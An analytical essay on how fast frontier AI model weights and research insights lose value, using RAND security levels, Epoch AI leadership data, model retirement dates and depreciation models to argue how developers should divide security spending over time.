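# How the rapid loss of value of frontier AI models should shape spending on their security

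## What AI developers protect, and why its value changes with time

A frontier model is an AI system at least as capable as any other at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and the work is expensive. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Competitors, criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal the results, so every developer has to decide how much to spend on security and which assets to guard most closely.

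Of those possessions, model weights and algorithmic insights matter most here. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them and has the hardware can run the model. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. A frontier model can lose most of its competitive value within months, once another model from its developer or a rival overtakes it, while the methods used to build it may stay useful for longer. Developers who plan security as if both kept their value permanently will probably spend too much on protecting one or too little on protecting the other.

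### The life of a model

OpenAI's GPT-5 went through the usual stages, starting with research. In this stage, before the new model exists, staff try out designs, training procedures and ways of preparing data, and some of the experiments fail. The developer has insights to protect but no weights for the new model. Sevilla and his co-authors assume that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3, an earlier model, in April 2025, and they estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development from then until GPT-5's launch. The figure covers everything OpenAI was researching in those months, because there is no clean way to assign a share of the spending to a single model.

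Training then turns insights, data and computing power into weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. Customers of the public service send requests and receive answers without holding the weights, but an organisation that runs the model on its own machines has a copy, which gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

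OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so GPT-5 was its flagship for about four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it before then. Over those four months, revenue from all of OpenAI's products exceeded the computing cost of serving them by roughly $2 billion, less than half of what the company had spent on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Sevilla and colleagues liken frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", though GPT-5 is a single case, and they chose OpenAI because its finances are the best documented. They also expect the research behind GPT-5 to inform later models such as GPT-6, which would make that research valuable even after GPT-5's weights were no longer at the frontier.

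Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public notice on ageing models, sorts its models into active, legacy, deprecated and, finally, retired. A legacy model gets no more updates. As of August 2026, the notice defines a deprecated model as one that still works but that Anthropic no longer recommends. Requests to a retired model fail. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 and has committed to preserving model weights. A thief who reaches a retired model's stored weights can still copy and run them, even though customers can no longer buy the model's answers.

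### What a thief gains

Stolen weights save the thief the whole cost of development. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use the weights, a thief needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the stolen file itself. The stolen copy also runs without the monitoring and restrictions that the developer imposes on paying customers. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the file. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is comparatively easy to notice or block. Even so, RAND counted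 at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A stolen insight does nothing until somebody builds with it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the counterpart to RAND's study of weights, sort insights by the point at which developers apply them:

- Some change how a developer designs or trains a model. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is the best-known example.
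- Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the developer trains the model further toward the answers that human raters prefer.
- A further group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

The definition excludes raw data, model weights and public knowledge. An insight may be a tuning trick that can be explained in a few sentences or a complete training system that can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

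A thief who stole the core technique for training on human feedback before researchers published it would have had no model to run, but could have used the technique to improve every language model they trained from then on. That would have required computing power, data and engineers that few organisations have. A thief without them might sell the technique to a better-equipped buyer or use it to close a single gap. The value of stolen weights varies less from thief to thief, because running a model takes far fewer resources than building one.

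In practice the two assets overlap, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A model's abilities can also be partly copied without stealing either asset, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use distillation to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. RAND also lists it as a route of attack, because a rival can train its own model on answers bought from the public service. A developer that sells access to its model therefore exposes some of the model's value, however well it guards the weights.

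### Commercial, strategic and harmful value

Commercial advantage is the most familiar reason to protect either asset. It comes from offering customers something that competitors cannot match, so it depends on what competitors have. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, customers gained an arguably better alternative to GPT-5. GPT-5's weights became less valuable to OpenAI, and to any company that might have stolen them, even though the weights themselves had not changed.

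A state's strategic lead is also relative, but the competitors are other states. Weights that no longer impress customers in California may still be more capable than any that developers in a rival country can build. Insights matter to states because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and her co-authors point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although public reports put their computing power and budget at about a tenth of those behind the American models. They credit better methods, including distillation, for at least part of that result. The budget comparison may be misleading, because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. In *A Sprint Toward Security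 Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's study of weights, proposes a national programme to secure American AI systems, arguing that AI is becoming part of the country's economy, defence and critical infrastructure.

Capacity for harm is the harm someone could do to other people with the asset, for example by breaking into computer systems or developing weapons. A better model elsewhere does not reduce it. It depends on the stolen model's abilities and the victims' defences, and a model that could help an attacker on its release day can give the same help after it is retired. Insights can carry this risk too, because methods for improving a finished model are often cheap, and a small team might apply them to a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that it is highly contested whether the spread of general improvements does more harm than good.

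Losses of the three kinds of value also fall on different people. A developer bears its own commercial losses, so it has a strong reason to budget for them. The public and the state bear most of the other losses, which a company would leave out if it considered only its own accounts.

### Attackers and security levels

In its 2024 study of weights, RAND introduced a scale of five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC), each with a matching security level. Its July 2026 study extended the scale to insights.

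| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access | 3: likely stops them |
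| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | 4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | 5: could plausibly stop most |

A weight security level (WSL) applies to weights and an insight security level (ISL) to insights. The insight levels build on the weight levels, since a developer that leaves its models unprotected also exposes some of the methods inside them. The two levels can differ, so a company that expects attackers to target the weights could aim for WSL4 and stay at ISL2.

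The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attackers of each class. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the weights study and consulted 20 for the insights study, only one of them for expertise in AI research. The specialists in the weights study largely agreed about what levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the measures of level 3 would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The table's entries for levels 4 and 5 are therefore much less certain than those for levels 1 and 2.

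A developer can use the scale to see what it would probably take to keep a given asset from a given attacker, but must still judge whether the asset is worth that effort. Brass-Gershovich and her co-authors deliberately do not quantify the damage from a theft, but they note that spending to protect an insight should take into account its shelf life, meaning how long it gives an advantage.

### Putting time into the calculation

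The half-life of an asset is the time it takes to lose half its value. The computing power needed to train a model can be measured in the same way. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to about one-eighth of the original amount after two years. Weights lose value partly because it becomes cheaper for others to train an equally good model.

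The loss if stolen is the present value of what the owner loses if someone copies the asset at a given moment. Present value is what future sums are worth today. The owner still has its own copy after the theft, so its loss consists of the customers and the lead it will lose because of the thief's copy. The theft doesn't change what the owner has already earned or spent on development. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent before the launch of GPT-5 is therefore a poor guide to what the company could have lost from a theft four months after the launch.

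Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of a new model's weights on release day would cost the developer $1 billion, and that this loss has a half-life of six months. The theft of the training method behind the model would cost $400 million, with a half-life of two years. On release day the weights deserve far more attention. A year later the loss from stolen weights has fallen to $250 million and the loss from the stolen method to about $283 million. After two years the figures are about $63 million and $200 million. The ranking of the two assets can therefore reverse even though neither asset has changed. Real values need not fall so smoothly, and a strong release by a competitor can remove a large part of a model's commercial value in a day. A developer has to decide how to divide its security budget between weights and insights such as training methods, and how to change that division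 over time.

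## How fast stolen weights lose their value

The example above used an invented half-life of six months. Stolen frontier weights have no public price, so a realistic figure has to come from indirect evidence: how long a model stays ahead of its competitors, how soon a free model matches it, what an equally capable model would cost to train, and how long the developer keeps selling the original.

### Time in the lead

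Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

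The seven-week figure measures how often the lead changes, and a model does not lose half its value on the day it drops to second place. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its score is higher by any amount. GPT-5's lead lasted 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025. The two models score 150.0 and 150.5, and the uncertainty range around each score is nine or ten points wide. A stricter test for a change of leader would make several of the 17 periods moderately longer. Adding new tests to the index can also change old scores, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven more tests had just been added.

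GPT-5 also lost its lead to a newer OpenAI model, as did o1-mini (to o1) and o3-pro (to GPT-5). These are three of the six longest leads on record. Theft of the old weights costs a developer less once another model takes the lead, whether that model is its own or a competitor's. When a developer overtakes itself, a thief with the old weights has the second-best model while the developer sells the best one, and most of the value worth protecting has moved to the new weights. A developer overtaken by a competitor has already lost some of the customers a thief might have taken, but it has no more valuable weights to guard.

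The index also gives a rough idea of how far a model falls behind. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that pace, it rises about two points in seven weeks and seven in six months. A typical leader therefore loses the top spot well before it loses most of its advantage over the rest of the market.

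### When a free model is as good

A thief gains little from weights that are no better than a model anyone can download. Several developers publish the weights of their models, so a closed model's weights are worth stealing for commercial use at most until an open-weight model matches it.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average delay between the two dates was four months. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the re-estimates that Epoch AI made by resampling the test results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the delay grows to six months.

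The average difference in score was 8 points, which suggests a slightly longer delay, since the frontier takes almost seven months to rise that much at 14 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a similar delay. It scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old.

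Even these figures may understate how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows. An average over many tests can also hide skills on which open models catch up faster or more slowly than average, including skills useful for cyberattacks.

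Suppose that stolen weights are valuable only while they are better than the best free model, and that this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing. Their half-life is then half the time free models take to catch up, which is two to three months for a delay of four to six months, and three and a half months for a delay of seven. This estimate may understate how long the weights keep their value, since a model that is equal on average may still be more reliable at a particular job, and a business that has built its products around one model may not want to switch.

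A state may compare stolen weights with what its own companies can build. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For a government that does not want to depend on foreign models, stolen weights could therefore stay useful more than three times as long when the gap is widest as when it is narrowest.

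### The falling cost of training an equal

Replacement cost, meaning what a rival would have to pay to train an equally capable model, is the easiest of these measures to turn into a half-life. If the cost falls by some factor each year, the half-life in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(factor). Published estimates of the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of capability range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, which leads to very different results:

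| Yearly fall | Half-life | Left after six months | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 58% | 33% |
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 50% | 25% |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 41% | 17% |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 25% | 6% |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 13% | 2% |

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses the fourfold annual fall for the value of not having to train a GPT-4-level model. That figure combines better methods with cheaper hardware. The eight-month halving for 2012 to 2023, mentioned earlier, covers methods alone and amounts to a 2.8-fold fall each year. If the price of computing power also halves every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the combined fall is exactly fourfold. Estimates therefore differ partly because only some of them include cheaper hardware.

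Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how the replacement model is made. A developer that has to invent its own improvements advances more slowly than one that follows a year later, copies published methods and trains on answers from existing models. An estimate based on followers will therefore show a steeper fall in value, and is more relevant here because a company that decides against theft would usually be a follower. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. If small new models are tuned to public tests, as Epoch AI suspects of many open-weight models, they will seem to match an older model before they do.

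DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, offers a rough check. It scores about 7 points higher on the ECI. The training costs already given, $78 million for GPT-4 and $5.6 million for V3, imply that the cost fell at least 4.4-fold a year, and more after allowing for V3's higher score. The two figures may not cover the same items, so the comparison shows only that fourfold is a cautious estimate. A sixtyfold annual fall is much harder to believe over a long period. After two years, it would put the cost of a GPT-4-level model at about $22,000, which seems possible, if at all, only by distilling an existing model.

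Stealing weights saves a rival more than the cost of computing power. The rival also avoids paying for the engineers, data and failed experiments needed to reach the final run, and none of these gets cheaper at the same rate as computing power. Training also takes time, and a company that is losing customers might pay a good deal to avoid months of work, even when that work has become cheap. For both reasons, the value of stolen weights to a thief probably falls somewhat more slowly than the cost of the training run. The owner's loss depends instead on what the thief does with the copy.

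### How long developers keep selling a model

A developer would have reason to keep offering an old model that still earned well, but OpenAI now withdraws its models from ChatGPT much sooner than it used to. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 13 February, and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. The news report *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints* gives 26 August as the date for o3. According to *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026), from the Chinese business-news site 财经网, OpenAI set 14 October for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding product, Codex. GPT-5.6 was released publicly on 9 July, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* gives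 23 December for its removal.

| Model | Public release | Date set for leaving ChatGPT | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | under 6 months |
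| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 5½ months |

The OpenAI models released since August 2025 have each had four to six months in ChatGPT, but they were the company's newest for much less time. GPT-5.6 arrived 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, which was the second choice or worse for the rest of its time in ChatGPT.

A company may withdraw a model that people still want. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's stated policy is to retire models that are two generations old because doing so "frees up compute" for better ones. OpenAI is short of chips, and a chip running an old model can't run a new one that earns more. A thief with spare hardware doesn't face that trade-off. OpenAI also keeps selling some models to software developers through its programming interface (API) after removing them from ChatGPT, and lists GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 among them. Reports differ on how widely GPT-5.6 is being withdrawn.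 Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reports that it is disappearing from all of OpenAI's services, while TechRadar names only ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

Some evidence suggests that demand for old models lasts. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because, it said, some paying users needed more time to switch and preferred the older model's conversational style. Infobae counted hundreds of posts asking the company to keep GPT-5.6, some from users who found it more reliable for cybersecurity work. Cost is another reason to stay with an old model. 凤凰网's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the withdrawal of GPT-5.5, argues that newer models use more and more tokens on reasoning, so forcing users to switch raises their bills. However, complaints come from the people who care most, and they don't show what share of customers would pay for an old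 model if they had the choice.

A model now earns money in its owner's main product for about half a year, and most of the income comes in the first part of that period. A smaller income from the API may last longer. A thief who offered a withdrawn model to people who liked it would take some customers from its successor, though probably not many.

### A market model of depreciation

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical preprint, put the effect of competitors' progress on a model's value into a formula. In their market a customer chooses among a few developers. The benefit of choosing a model is θ ln K − p, plus a random element for personal taste. K is the model's capability, p is its price, and θ measures how strongly customers react to differences in capability. These choices add up to what economists call a logit market, in which a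 firm's share of sales is

share = K^θ · e^(−p) ÷ (the sum of K^θ · e^(−p) over all firms).

The denominator includes every firm's capability, so when one firm improves its model, the others lose market share. Suppose four firms have equally capable models and equal prices, so each has 25% of the market. Three of them then improve their models by 10%, while the fourth does nothing. With θ at 2.5, the value Zhang and Zhang use, 1.1^2.5 is about 1.27, so the fourth firm's share falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 1.27), or 20.8%, and it loses a sixth of its sales.

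From this market Zhang and Zhang arrive at a formula for the yearly rate of depreciation:

δ = δ0 + δ1 × g + δ2 × gap, with δ1 = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N).

Here δ0 covers wear on servers and the upkeep of code, and is set at 8%. The growth rate of the frontier is g, and N is the number of firms. The gap is the logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the firm's own, so it is zero for the leader. Its coefficient, δ2, is set at 0.6. With four firms, δ1 is 1 + 2.5 × 0.75, or about 2.9. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, a leader that stops improving loses 2.9 × 10%, or nearly 30%, of its model's value in a year, before counting δ0. The gap term adds about 6 percentage points to that rate after one year without improvement, and about 12 after two.

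A rate of 29% a year means a half-life of 2.4 years, or two years including the growing gap. That is far longer than any of the other evidence suggests, because the formula assumes the frontier grows by 10% a year. Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can look up the right value of g, but one can calculate the value that a given half-life implies. Leaving out the wear on servers, which doesn't affect a stolen file, the formula gives a half-life of six months if the frontier grows by about 48% a year and three months if it grows by about 96%. Either rate seems easier to reconcile with a fourfold yearly fall in training costs than 10% does.

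The formula is also only a straight-line approximation, which holds when all firms are nearly equal and growth is small. At a 25% share, each 1% improvement by the other firms reduces the idle firm's remaining sales by about 1.9%, but the reduction rises to 2.5% as its share approaches zero. The preprint also does not show how δ1 was derived. Its expression for the worth of a little extra capability, θ × share × (1 − share) ÷ K, implies a loss of only 12.5% in the same example if prices and total demand stay fixed. The simulations use a δ1 of 1.5, about half the value from the formula, which gives a loss of 23% a year including wear. Zhang and Zhang report that an idle leader in the simulation falls from a quarter of the market to almost nothing within three years, but a 23% annual decline would leave it with about half its original share.

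There is also reason to doubt their most dramatic result, in which one firm that raises its research effort by half takes nearly the whole market within five years. The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's advantage over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI models are becoming a commodity and no firm will take the whole market. Customers who see little difference between models can switch easily, but they also pay less for any one of them, so a theft would destroy less profit.

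The account of what drives depreciation holds despite these objections. A model loses value faster when the frontier moves faster, when more firms compete and when customers care more about small differences. The share formula also gives the market share an owner loses to a theft, although Zhang and Zhang do not pursue this use. If a thief sells an identical copy at the same price, the owner's share falls from s to s ÷ (1 + s). An owner with 25% of the market drops to 20%, a loss of 5 percentage points. If the three competitors become 30% better before the theft, the owner's share has already fallen to 14.7%, and the thief's copy takes only another 1.9 points. The competitors' improvement therefore reduces the model's own sales by 41% and the loss from a theft by 62%.

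The owner's loss from theft falls faster than the model's sales because a thief's copy takes customers from every firm in proportion to that firm's market share, and an outdated model has few customers to take. While the owner's share is small, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so the half-life of the loss is about half that of the model's sales. This result assumes that the thief competes openly for the same customers. A stolen model would be hard to sell openly in countries where the owner could sue, and an intelligence agency might never sell it.

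### When running the model is the main expense

A model can produce better answers if it uses more computing power for inference, the process of producing answers, for example by reasoning for longer. Ord argues that heavy reliance on inference makes weights less worth stealing. Suppose that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computing power per answer. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training, so the hundredfold increase has the effect of training with about 25 times as much computing power. A thief who stole the weights would get only the GPT-4-level model and would have to pay for the extra inference on every answer to match the developers' results.

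A thief who wants to serve as many users as a leading company does will pay much more in these running costs than the theft saved in training costs. A given number of chips can also handle only a hundredth as many tasks. The theft is then worth no more than the training of a GPT-4-level model, a value that Ord expects to fall fourfold each year. His argument therefore lowers the weights' initial value more than it changes their half-life.

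It applies much less to a thief with plenty of hardware, such as a large cloud company or a wealthy state, which may already own the chips. Ord himself points out that inference, unlike training, can be concentrated on the hardest problems, and an intelligence agency may have only a few thousand questions that matter to it. At RAND's 2024 price for running a model, an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning would cost under $5. Larger models cost more to run, but even a hundred times that sum would be small for a state-funded operation.

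Ord also considers the possibility that developers spend the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, keep the best results and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its Go program, in this way. The program searched through thousands of possible moves, then learned to predict the outcome of the search without carrying it out. After such training, the weights contain the benefit of computing power the developer has already paid for, and a thief gets that benefit for free. Companies can use inference in both ways at once, so the effect on the value of the weights may differ between models.

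### A working range

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with the commercial value of a leading general-purpose model halving every three to eight months after its public release. Six months is a reasonable half-life for planning. It matches a fourfold yearly fall in training costs, but it is somewhat long if open-weight models need only four to six months to catch up. A three-month half-life corresponds to a yearly decay rate δ of about 2.8 and leaves about 6% of the original value after a year. An eight-month half-life corresponds to a δ of about 1.0 and leaves about 35%.

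The lower end suits a model in a crowded market when the thief would compete for the same customers. A free equivalent arrives soon, and the loss from theft falls faster than the model's sales. The upper end is more suitable when the thief can't use the free equivalent or has little time to train a replacement. For a state whose own developers are 14 months behind, even eight months may be too short. Models with a rare skill could also hold their value longer, since open-weight models that match their average performance may still lag in that skill.

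All these numbers depend on the current pace of releases. GPT-4 led for almost a year when competitors were fewer and slower, and a general slowdown would lengthen the half-life of every model already on the market. One strong release can also remove much of a model's value at once, so a developer that plans with a half-life of six months should revise its estimate after each major release, including its own.

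## How long research methods stay valuable

Some research methods stay valuable for years, but others stop giving an advantage before the model that introduced them has left the market. Many people expect methods to hold their value longer than weights, which lose half their commercial value in roughly three to eight months. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that methods invented now would still matter years later when he argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies should secure their research secrets years before their weights.

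### Replacement and rediscovery

An insight stops giving its owner an advantage when a better method replaces it or when a competitor finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight's shelf life depends on both events. To estimate it, a developer has to predict whether a training technique will still be among the best in, say, three years, and how long another organisation will need to discover it. The researchers judge that some advantages last only weeks and that others might last for years, but they did not measure these durations.

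Once a better method exists, hardly anyone has a reason to steal the old one. But when a competitor rediscovers a method, it still works as well as before, so it is still worth stealing for everyone who hasn't found it.

Suppose that better methods replace insights of a certain kind at a rate of a per year, and that competitors rediscover them at a rate of b. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the share of these insights that still give an advantage after t years is

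e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a + b)t).

The depreciation rate δ is therefore a + b, and the half-life is ln 2 ÷ (a + b). If replacement alone would halve the advantage in three years and rediscovery alone would halve it in one, a is 0.23, b is 0.69 and the combined half-life is nine months, which is shorter than either. The combined half-life depends mostly on the faster process. Slowing rediscovery's half-life from one year to two adds more than five months, while slowing replacement's from three years to six adds less than six weeks.

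For a method to have a half-life of at least two years, a and b together can't exceed 0.35 a year, and each additional competitor raises b. If each of four competitors would take four years on average to find a method, the first will find it after about one year on average. That makes b about 1 a year, even if no better method appears.

The formula describes the average of many insights. A single insight may keep most of its value until a competitor matches it, and b may rise sharply once a product built on the insight goes on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can notice some insights, such as the concept of a reasoning model, from a system's behaviour. Outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick this way.

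### What a method adds to later models

A method such as training on human feedback can improve every later model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage. Growing budgets can make the benefit larger with each generation, even if the method never improves. For example, if a method cuts training costs by 20%, and a developer would otherwise spend $300 million on training this year and double its spending each year, the method saves $60 million in the first year, $120 million in the second and $240 million in the third. If the chance that the method still gives an advantage halves every year, the expected saving stays at $60 million a year. These figures are invented, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. A larger training budget next year adds nothing to the value of existing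 weights, so their decline has no similar offset.

The benefit of a research method can also come years after its invention. Researchers described training on human preferences in 2017, but it was March 2022 when OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained this way to follow instructions. A thief who stole the idea before its publication in 2017 would probably have had no language model good enough to benefit from it.

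Even a thief with computing power, data and skilled staff needs time to turn a method into a model. A company that understood a competitor's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It would also have to work out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still need trial and error despite what they learn from competitors.

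### From first use to replication

A few well-known methods have dates that allow a rough comparison.

| Method | Start | End | Interval | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Published in June 2017 | Still in use | Over nine years | Useful life |
| Kaplan scaling rule | Published in January 2020 | Chinchilla rule, March 2022 | 26 months | Useful life |
| AlphaFold 2 | Presented in late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | Time until others came close |
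| Training models to reason, from early work | OpenAI had it by November 2023 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 14 months | Time until a competitor published an equivalent |
| Training models to reason, from product release | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Time until a competitor published an equivalent |

The transformer has been useful for more than nine years, which is strong evidence that a method can stay valuable through many generations of models. It provides no evidence about how long a method can be kept secret, because Google published it in 2017 and anyone with enough computing power could use it from then on.

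Developers use scaling rules to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and his colleagues published the first influential rule, which favoured larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A company that copied the Kaplan rule would therefore have made its models too large and trained them on too little data. Later research traced this error partly to the small models in the original experiments.

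In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders write that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. Delaying publication longer would have given DeepMind no extra advantage over those two companies, but it might have held back developers who had not made the discovery. The same insight can therefore stay valuable for longer against some competitors than against others.

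The same is true of the reasoning method behind o1. The last two rows of the table differ by ten months because OpenAI's project, then known as Q*, existed at least that long before the product. A thief who copied the research in November 2023 could have gained up to 14 months on DeepSeek, minus the time needed to use it. A thief who copied it on the release date could have gained at most about four months. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, stealing it by then would have gained Anthropic very little. Epoch AI estimates that R1, DeepSeek's reproduction of the method, took about a tenth of o1's training computation, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

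None of these competitors replaced the method. Developers still train models to reason, so in the formula, a has been close to zero and b accounts for nearly all of the lost value.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, lost its lead more gradually. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training details. Their program scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the missing details the same day RoseTTAFold appeared, so nobody knows how long the rest of its advantage would have lasted.

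These cases are too few for an average, and the selection is biased in two directions. The table probably understates how long the best-kept secrets last, because outsiders can't list a valuable method that a developer has kept secret for five years. It also favors methods with long useful lives, because methods become famous partly through continued use, and most inventions have a shorter useful life than the transformer.

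### A few innovations account for most of the gains

How long an insight stays valuable matters more if the insight is also a large improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which innovations reduced the computing power needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computing power needed for the same performance.

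They first changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most of the components they tested gave less than a twofold gain. They then trained transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule contributed another 3.7-fold, and the remaining innovations in their tally together contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplying these gains gives a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla rule for about 16%.

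If later innovations follow the same pattern, most of a developer's secrets are minor and one or two are worth more than all the others combined. The percentages make the evidence for this pattern look stronger than it is. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the tally excludes better training data and everything since 2023, including training models to reason. However, the two largest innovations still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25%.

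By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the estimate that training requirements halve every eight months, tested whether the benefit of new methods grows with scale and found the effect negligible. Its statistical analysis used the published results of hundreds of models that differed in many respects at once. Gundlach and colleagues compared designs directly, which is better evidence about the transformer in particular, though only at small sizes.

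An effect that grows with scale would also determine who gains from a theft. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T at 10, an improvement in A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but a further improvement from 10 to 100 adds nothing. A thief with few chips could steal a brilliant method and see no benefit. Real methods are less extreme, and even a small developer would have gained about eightfold from the transformer, but a developer with a large budget would have gained several hundredfold.

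The same paper suggests another reason for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have invented methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, a developer short of chips might find different methods that suit its own scale, and the leaders' secrets would be less useful to it.

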